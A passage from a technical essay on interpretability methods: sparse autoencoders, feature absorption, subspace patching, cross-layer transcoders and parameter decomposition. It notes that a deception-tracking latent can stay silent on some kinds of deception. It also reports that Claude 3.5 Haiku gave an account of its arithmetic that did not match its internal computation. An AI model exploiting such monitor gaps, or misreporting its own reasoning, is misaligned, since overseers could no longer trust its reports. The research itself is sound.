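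The sign of neuron 1's effect can change as well. Setting neuron 1 to zero weakens the reading for feature 2 when only feature 2 is active, but strengthens it from 1/2 to 3/4 when feature 1 is active too. A researcher could therefore describe neuron 1 as supporting or suppressing feature 2, depending on the prompts.

The neurons also do not nest inside the features the way neurons nest inside the half adders of a full adder. Features 2 and 3 each involve both neurons, with the same shares, and differ only in the sign of neuron 2's activation. They therefore have the same member neurons, although they stand for different things. Feature 1 coincides with a single neuron, so it is no larger than that neuron.

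### Real neurons and arbitrary axes

The triangle is a simplified case because its hidden layer has no nonlinear function. A researcher could rotate all three directions by 90 degrees, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs, but feature 1 would now lie along neuron 2. Which neuron belongs to which feature therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The same is true of the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream.

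The nonlinear function in an MLP block removes this freedom, but neurons there can share features too. Elhage's team also trained networks with a relu in the hidden layer, and at moderate sparsity, two neurons stored three features in a kind of binary code. In an idealised version, the three features activate the two neurons as (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting the first neuron to zero would turn the code for the first feature into the code for the third, so the ablation would look like evidence about the wrong feature.

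### Removing a feature instead of a neuron

Since the neurons are shared, it seems natural to remove the feature itself. One common way is to project out its direction, which removes everything in the activation that lies along it:

h − (h · d1) d1

In the triangle, d1 lies along neuron 1, so projecting it out has the same effect as setting neuron 1 to zero, including the damage to feature 2. Projecting out d2, which isn't aligned with either neuron, would also lower feature 1 to 3/4, so the damage doesn't depend on a feature's direction lining up with a neuron.

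When features share neurons, a researcher can mistake a feature for a member of the circuit. Suppose a behaviour depends on feature 2, and a researcher projects out feature 1's direction on prompts where feature 1 is inactive. The score falls by a quarter because the projection removes part of feature 2, but the researcher concludes that feature 1 contributes to the behaviour.

Subtracting only feature 1's contribution, x1·d1, is safer. When feature 1 is inactive, this changes nothing, so feature 2 stays at 1. When both are active, it removes the interference, and feature 2 rises from 1/2 to 1. But the researcher has to know x1, and the network's own reading of x1 is unreliable when features interfere. With both active, that reading is 1/2 instead of 1, so subtracting half of d1 raises feature 2 only to 3/4. In a trained language model, the researcher also doesn't know the directions in advance.

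### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Sparse autoencoders are the usual attempt to find both. A researcher trains one on a model's activation vectors h from a large body of text. It computes its approximation ĥ in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, a learned unit that has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The function σ keeps latents from becoming negative. Training minimises

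‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · P(f)

where P(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents are active, or as their activations grow, and λ sets its strength. The researcher chooses the number of latents, usually many more than the model has dimensions at that point. The hope is that each latent corresponds to a feature that the model uses. The two words are worth keeping apart here, because the main objections concern cases in which latents and features don't match.

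A dictionary with latents for d1, d2 and d3 would describe the triangle well as long as only one feature is active at a time. But d1 + d2 equals −d3, so an autoencoder with six latents can use the extra three for the opposite directions and represent any pair of features with one active latent. The penalty favours this solution, which reconstructs the activations perfectly, but half of its latents stand for pairs such as "features 1 and 2 together".

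### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues cite an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that track a word's first letter in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary they found two for L, one for lower case and one for upper case. To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best k latents and checked whether adding another greatly improved its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and counts an extra latent as a split if it raises F1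 by more than 0.03. The number of splits therefore depends on a threshold, as the size of a circuit does.

Chanin's team doesn't regard such a split as a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to identify, and whether one latent for L or two is more useful depends on the purpose. The split mainly changes the number of members in a circuit. A circuit that uses the first letter could include one latent for L in a small dictionary and two in a larger one.

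### Feature absorption

A related but more serious fault is that a latent can be inactive on a word that fits its apparent meaning. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues then found that latent 1085 carried the missing information about the first letter. Its direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the one in latent 6510. On "short", latent 1085 is active about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally is, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter much more than setting any other latent to zero. After the researchers removed only the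 "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it, because the penalty favors using fewer latents. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short". On the word "short", the model's activation contains s + t. A dictionary with latents for s and t needs both to rebuild this activation, while one with latents for s and s + t can rebuild it equally well using only the second. A dictionary can combine directions in this way whenever one feature always comes with a more general one.

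Absorption doesn't require superposition. In a toy experiment, the researchers gave an autoencoder four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. The researchers also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and varying the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

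A researcher who builds circuits from latents can therefore miss a member even when the model has no backup or redundancy. On a prompt about "short", removing latent 6510 changes nothing because it is already inactive. The researcher might conclude that the first-letter feature isn't part of the circuit for spelling that word, but the model did use the feature, and another latent represented it. Monitoring has the same weakness, since a latent that seems to track deception could be inactive on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

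### Is there a dictionary of the right size?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a big enough dictionary lists the model's real features. Such a list would be a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries on the same place in GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also compared two published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

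Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting latents from a larger one, one at a time. A latent contributed new information if it improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, and duplicated existing information if it made the reconstruction worse. Cosine similarity between latents predicted fairly well which would happen, so they used it to sort the rest, with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2.

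By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, or about 43 per cent, had no counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it is active, the smallest dictionary's average error was 3.29 and the second-smallest's was 2.52, a wider gap than on other text. So part of a small dictionary's error comes from features it lacks. The largest dictionary, with 128 times as many latents as the smallest, still had an error of 1.14, compared to 2.72 for the smallest.

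Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents can often be broken down further. Leask's team trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, and it learned to rebuild them from only 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

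They checked these breakdowns with a language model, which read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the matching latent out of five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 per cent. But the meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another is still unexplained and may not break down in the same way.

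Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a complete list of atomic features, and they recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Their evidence covers two models and provides little information about other ways of finding features. They leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Nested levels or rival decompositions

Large dictionaries have narrower latents than small ones, but the two latents for L show that a narrower latent need not be at a lower compositional level. "Starts with a lower-case l" is a more specific version of "starts with L", as a spaniel is a kind of dog, and not a working part of it.

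The Einstein example looks more like parts and wholes, because the latent's direction is roughly a sum of the meta-latents' directions. But the sum may be only an aggregate, with one later unit responding to the "German" component and another to the "scientist" component, each as it would for any other person. Or a later neuron might respond only when the whole combination is present, in which case Einstein would function as a single variable in the model. A researcher could try to distinguish these cases by removing just the "German" component and checking what changes. The experiments with meta-latents don't answer this question, because they tested how well meta-latents rebuild and describe the latents.

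Some dictionaries overlap without nesting. Leask's team illustrates this with three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. "Blue square" falls under both "blue" and "square", so it has no single place in a hierarchy. In the real dictionaries, too, some latents closely resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary. Such dictionaries are rival descriptions of the same activations, although the features in one may be easy to translate into the other.

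Another approach is to build the nesting into the autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces an autoencoder with several nested dictionaries. To use invented sizes, the smallest might contain the first 1,000 latents and the next the first 4,000. Training requires each dictionary to rebuild the input by itself, so the early latents have to be general, and the later ones can add detail. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should give priority to finding consistent features, describes the inner dictionaries in this way.

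This should make absorption harder. If the smallest dictionary has no latent for "short", it can represent the word's first letter only with its "starts with S" latent, which therefore has to stay active. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method tends to do best or nearly best on tests such as removing a chosen concept from a model, but it doesn't fully solve the known faults or guarantee the same features when someone repeats the training or changes the sparsity.

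Even if it did, the nesting would be weak evidence of levels in the model. The training objective requires general latents to come first and specific ones later, so it would produce that order for almost any set of activations. An experiment on the model is needed to find out whether it computes the specific features from the general ones, the general from the specific, or neither.

### One true decomposition or many

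In 2025, Lee Sharkey and colleagues described the aim of this work as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division, and argue that feature splitting is an anomaly only if it does. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several overlapping models. On this view, a researcher needn't choose between one latent for L and two.

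Elhage and colleagues hoped for more than that for a practical reason: a method that lists every feature in a model would be a large step towards showing that a certain kind of circuit, such as one for deception, doesn't exist. A researcher can't show this with a partial dictionary, however useful. The dictionary must be complete, but it needn't be unique. Two dictionaries that divided the colours and shapes differently would both be adequate for an audit if neither left anything out.

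Elhage's team also suggested defining a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, which would make features independent of the researcher's purpose. They admit this is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can train the larger network to check, and an even larger one might divide the same property again.

Pluralism seems right about splitting, but it doesn't justify absorption. Someone who labels latent 6510 "starts with S" predicts that it will be active on "short", which is false whatever the purpose of the research. The label "starts with S, except for certain words" would be accurate, but someone would have to identify those words. Likewise, a dictionary with no latent for "make sure" is incomplete for explaining any behaviour that depends on that phrase.

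If two dictionaries predict different results for the same intervention, an experiment can decide between them, as it can between rival circuits. A claim that a latent belongs to a circuit should name the dictionary and its size, and the researcher should choose both before seeing which circuit looks best.

### Training models to share less

Autoencoders are used to disentangle a model's features after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to keep them from becoming entangled during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages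 the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15 with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The candidate units were individual neurons, individual channels of attention heads, and individual places where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted the next token equally well.

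One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
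3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head and the neurons have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. This makes it much easier to see where the circuit ends than in GPT-2 small, although the circuit's members are ten layers apart.

The researchers tested circuits by keeping only the circuit, which preserved performance on the task, and by removing only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. They preferred replacing activations with averages to activation patching, because patching would have missed units that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that copy a variable's name.

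The researchers also used a circuit for nested lists to predict errors in the full model. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did make more mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone because the researchers found the circuit before they found the errors.

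Gao and colleagues report that concepts in these models are still spread over several units that also do other things, especially in harder tasks, although much less than in dense models. They also say that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires the model to keep working when a researcher replaces the value of any supposedly irrelevant unit with its value on random other text, and when the researcher swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

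A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also points out that a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so understanding what it does on one kind of text may not show whether it belongs to a circuit used on another.

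The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao's team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Part of the problem is that graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros.

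A clear circuit in a sparse model also doesn't identify the members of the corresponding circuit in a dense one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the single channel that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they call the results preliminary. The results suggest that the dense model represents the type of mark in a way that can be changed through the bridge, but they don't show which of its neurons do so or how much each contributes.

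## Judging membership when a representation spans directions or layers

In the sparse models that Gao's team trained, a single channel represents the type of quotation mark, and a researcher can test it by itself. Some variables have no such unit, because they need two directions at once or because the model builds them up over many layers. Researchers can look for other kinds of unit, such as a plane, a feature that writes to many layers, or a piece of a weight matrix. But a wider choice of units makes it easier to find one that has the right effect for the wrong reason.

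### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. In an idealised version, day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where k is 0 for Monday and 6 for Sunday. Moving forward one day is then the same rotation from any starting day, but it needs both coordinates. The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The second rises from 0 to 0.78 between Monday and Tuesday, but falls from 0.97 to 0.43 between Wednesday and Thursday.

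Engels's team calls a feature like this irreducible, meaning roughly that no choice of axes divides it into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

For that behaviour, the member of the circuit is the plane that contains the circle. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane describe it equally well, so there is no reason to single out one direction as the member. If a researcher removed only the second coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday would become indistinguishable, while Monday would not move. Testing one direction at a time therefore gives results that depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

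Some of the variation within the plane has no role in the model's computation. Engels's team had found that the circles represent time continuously, with an early hour shifting a day's representation towards the previous day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model uses the points between two days. They moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states.

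They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured which hour it predicted. Moving the weekday's activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour. Equally large changes in a direction outside the circle's plane, defined by the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one or two hours. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by up to 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. The plane therefore seems to belong to the circuit for weekday sums but not to the one for predicting the hour, even though its activation varies slightly with the hour.

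### Searching for a subspace

Researchers rarely know in advance which plane or direction carries a variable. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds one by training. The researcher proposes an algorithm, chooses a variable in it and decides how many dimensions the variable may occupy. Let h be the activation on one prompt, h* the activation on another, and P the projection onto a candidate subspace. The patched activation is

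h′ = h + P(h* − h)

This copies the subspace's contents from the second run and leaves the rest of the first run unchanged. For the weekday plane, a researcher might run "two days after Monday" and copy in the plane from "two days after Thursday". If the plane encodes the starting day, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. The search adjusts the subspace until the network's answers match the algorithm's on as many swaps as possible. Patching a single neuron is the special case in which the subspace is that neuron's axis.

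The number of dimensions matters because a subspace covering the whole layer would copy everything, including information unrelated to the variable. Mueller and colleagues prefer small units, so they favour the subspace with the fewest dimensions.

### A patch can open a pathway the model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a subspace can pass this test even if the model doesn't use it to carry the variable. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, p and q. The value of p is −1 on the Louvre prompt and 1 on the Colosseum prompt, but no later unit takes p as input. Later units take q as input, but q is 0 on both prompts. Information about the landmark reaches the output by some other route.

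| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre run | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum run | 1 | 0 |
| Louvre run, p copied from the Colosseum run | 1 | 0 |
| Louvre run, q copied from the Colosseum run | −1 | 0 |
| Louvre run, the diagonal between p and q copied | 0 | 1 |

Copying p or q alone doesn't change the output. But if the researcher copies the diagonal direction, which weights p and q equally, part of the difference in p carries over to q. Later units then receive a q of 1, and the answer may switch to Rome. A search that rewards successful swaps will favour the diagonal, because it combines a number that tracks the landmark with one that affects the output.

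Makelov's team found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and in experiments on factual recall. A successful patch along such a direction shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it, because q never equals 1 on real prompts. In the terms of matched interlevel experiments, the patch is a successful stimulation that doesn't meet the matching condition.

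Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They showed that it also covers explanations that seem intuitive and desirable. They also argued that the illusions Makelov's team found in practice came from how the team trained and tested its subspaces.

The reply weakens the general objection to subspace patching but does not refute the example of p and q. A sensible check is to split the subspace into the part that affects later units and the part that does not, then patch only the first. In the example, this removes the effect. A researcher can also check whether the patched activations resemble any that the model produces on real prompts. Failing either check is a reason to investigate further before calling the subspace a member, though the reply shows that this may not be enough to reject it.

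*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that a linear search can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the researchers made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper notes that finding an imitation doesn't prove the real variable is absent, since the model might represent it in a way the search can't find.

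### When any algorithm fits any network

A subspace search can use only linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the result that Gauderis's team cites, that under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm can fit any network if the map is unrestricted. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden activations, which lets a sufficiently powerful map recover the input and compute everything from it.

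A very small network shows how. It stores two binary digits, a and b, and copies both to its output. Someone claims that it instead computes s, which is 1 if exactly one digit is 1, and later recovers a from s and b. The claim is false, but this relabelling of the hidden states supports it:

| Hidden state: a, b | Relabelled: s, b |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

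Suppose the network is running on (0, 0) and a researcher copies in s from a run on (0, 1). The relabelled state becomes (1, 0), which translates back to the hidden state (1, 0), so the network outputs (1, 0). The false algorithm gives the same output as the network here and on every other swap. But the network itself never computed s, which came from the relabelling each time the researcher applied it.

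Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in real architectures. On the indirect-object task, their flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The maps could also align the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs, linear maps made the first layer look easier to align with the algorithm than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

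Requiring the map to be linear keeps the claim from being trivial. In the copying network, no linear map makes the false algorithm work. To handle a swap between 0, 0 and 1, 0, the map has to copy the first digit. A swap between 0, 0 and 0, 1 has to change the first digit by the same amount, so the map would also have to add the second digit to the first. A swap between 0, 0 and 1, 1 would then change the first digit by 2, but the algorithm requires no change.

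But the restriction is justified only if the model stores its variables linearly, and the evidence for that is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have one. (The weekday circle counts as linear in this sense because it lies in a flat plane.) Sutter's team cites several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, a linear search will miss some members.

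A researcher who suspects a non-linear representation can still use a more flexible map if they have a baseline for comparison. Sutter's team found that perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task required simpler maps as training progressed, so a useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that map also succeeds, success on the trained network isn't evidence that the model has the variable.

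### Features that write to many layers

Planes and subspaces still lie within one layer. Anthropic's researchers introduced a unit in 2025 that doesn't, the feature of a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what an MLP block does, predicting the block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of a model's MLP blocks together. If a_k holds the activations of the features that read from the residual stream at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP block in layer ℓ is

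ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Each feature reads at one layer and has separate output weights for that layer and each later one. Training makes the predictions match the real outputs while keeping few features active.

Suppose a model detects a landmark in layer 2 and adds 1 to the residual stream along some direction. The MLP block in layer 5 responds by adding another 2 in the same direction. A separate transcoder for each layer would need one feature in layer 2 and one in layer 5. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that reads at layer 2 and writes 1 there and 2 at layer 5. This makes the circuit shorter and easier to read.

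The feature's layer is also partly a matter of convention. Researchers usually list the feature under layer 2, where it reads, but two-thirds of its effect comes from the MLP block in layer 5. Someone who edited only the weights in layer 2 would be relying on layer 5 to respond as before. The feature's label is not enough to determine which MLP blocks belong to the circuit, because the real block in layer 5 is a member even though the diagram shows no separate unit there.

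### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used these features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. For prompts such as "calc: 36+59=", they replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes directly to another. To make these contributions easy to calculate, they fixed the attention weights at their values from the original run, so each contribution is the source feature's activation multiplied by a constant.

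The graph contains two main paths that run in parallel:

| | Reads from 59 | Combines both numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Add something near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something that ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. The full adder, by contrast, works column by column. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

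To identify what each feature does, the researchers recorded its activity on sums of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a grid. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" appears as evenly spaced parallel lines, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a grid of isolated points. This second feature was also active in text with no written sum, such as journal citations where the year can be found by adding the volume number to the founding date. The same feature can therefore belong to the circuits for several behaviours.

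Each entry in the table can stand for several features, which the researchers grouped by hand because they seemed to play the same role. A group may be only an aggregate, in which each feature adds a little to the same signal. Grouping makes a graph readable, but another researcher could group the features differently.

Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder leaves an error term, which the graph shows as a separate error node for each MLP block and token position. With these nodes included, the graph's total matches the original model on that prompt. But error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so readers can see that something unidentified affected the answer without being able to trace where it came from. An error node could also contain a member of the circuit.

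A graph of the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested their graphs by intervention. They raised or suppressed a group of features in the original model and measured the effect on later groups and on the output. If the addition graph is right, disturbing the last-digit path should mostly change the final digit, and disturbing the other path should mostly change the size of the answer. Because each feature writes to many layers, researchers also have to choose which layers to apply the change to, and they can look for its effects only after the last of those layers.

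Even a successful intervention leaves parts of the computation unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to 36 and 59. The graph also covers only one prompt, and Lindsey's team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that transcoders have wider layers than the original model and often different non-linear units. A transcoder can therefore perform computations that the original architecture can't, and may learn a different internal structure that produces similar outputs.

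### Pieces of the weights as units

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights instead of replacing the model. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, a component could include weights from several layers because it was a full set of weights for the whole network, most of them possibly zero. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the training objective: the components have to add up to the original weights, only a few should be active on any one input, and each should be simple. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that storing the components took a lot of memory because each was as large as the model.

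The stochastic version saves memory by dividing each weight matrix W separately into simple pieces:

W ≈ U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

The piece U_cV_cᵀ reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For example, the weights from the half adder's inputs to its two neurons are

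W = [1 1; 1 1]

A single piece reads a + b and writes it to both h1 and h2. The decomposition could instead use two pieces, one for each neuron. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the single piece is needed on three of the four possible inputs. With two pieces, the one for h1 is needed on three inputs and the one for h2 on one, for a total of four uses. A method that minimises use would therefore select the single piece. That piece belongs to the carry circuit, even though it also feeds h1, which is outside the circuit.

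Bushnaq and colleagues report that, in toy models whose mechanisms are known, parameter decomposition can find mechanisms that don't line up with neurons, heads or layers, that operate on features in superposition, or that have several dimensions. It has also found induction heads in a small transformer trained on a simple induction task.

### A stricter test of what can be left out

Bushnaq's team then developed an adversarial version, called VPD. A second network assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can be kept, partly removed or fully removed. The model's predictions should remain the same for every combination of these numbers, so the method searches for the combinations that change the predictions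 most and trains to reduce that change.

VPD's test is stricter than removing everything outside the circuit at once, which would miss two pieces whose effects cancel out. VPD has to include both pieces in the circuit, because removing either alone changes the score.

VPD's test wouldn't detect a missing backup, though. In the earlier model with four units, A and B can each support the answer and N lowers the score. The circuit of A and N passes even though it omits B, because A is always present and so adding or removing B makes no difference. The test would detect the missing N in a circuit that contained only A. To find a missing backup, a researcher still has to remove members of the circuit, as Wang's completeness criterion requires.

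Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever used. On average, 205 were needed at each token position. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number used, whereas transcoders kept yielding more features as their dictionaries grew. This is evidence against feature splitting, at least in this model.

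Their example of a circuit starts with "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the graph for this prediction in two ways:

| | Pruned without adversarial tests | Pruned with adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the graph | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her" under the most damaging partial removals found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

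The six pieces form two paths. One carries information from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb and raises the score of pronouns. Removing the last piece of the first path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The six pieces seem to belong to the circuit, but their graph leaves out others that suppress competing predictions. They are enough if a circuit only has to produce the answer, but the graph with 150 pieces is a safer guide for someone who plans to change other parts of the model.

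The pieces also span attention heads. The model's second layer contains a previous-token head, but other heads in the layer do some of the same work. Bushnaq's team found one piece in the query weights and one in the key weights that together produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. If this is common, a list of heads will often include some that do only part of a job and much else.

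VPD is less successful at letting a unit span layers. Each piece belongs to one matrix, and only a separate clustering step can join pieces from different layers into a larger component. Bushnaq's team rarely used that step. The clustering also compares pieces only at the same token position, so it could miss the connection between the parts of an induction circuit, which act at different positions.

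The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the important pieces present, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12 per cent of its training. Extending the search for damaging combinations from 20 steps to 320 increased the divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones from 0.83 to 40.2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the decomposition only partly meets the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Bushnaq's team doesn't think a decomposition should meet this requirement fully, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference in circuits that are otherwise idle. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to demand, and suggest basing it on the interventions a researcher expects to make.

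According to one commenter on the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method also has trouble separating circuits in the same layer if they are all active on every token, because it relies on differences in when circuits are used.

### Parameter decomposition in larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, scaled to larger models by training each set of pieces to reproduce the output of its own weight matrix instead of the output of the whole network. Their method, ASPD, also ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and uses the piece only when that feature is active. To compare ASPD with VPD on a single matrix in each of three models, they gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth from another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

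| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD's pieces were barely distinguishable from chance in the two larger models. The rival method's developers made this comparison using only one matrix per model, so it doesn't establish how well either method would decompose a whole large model.

The largest model that Cao and colleagues fully decomposed was GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices. This let them study parts of individual heads in the indirect-object circuit. When they removed one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights from head 8.6, which helps steer attention away from the repeated name, the head's characteristic attention pattern largely disappeared. Other pieces were coarser than the known mechanism. One in head 5.5 responded to any token that follows a name,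 whereas the circuit depends on which name the token follows.

ASPD drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or worse results. Its pieces are easier to interpret and it works in larger models, but a piece's inactivity on a prompt is weaker evidence that the piece lies outside the circuit. To support that conclusion, a researcher would have to remove the supposedly irrelevant pieces in several combinations and check that the behaviour remains.
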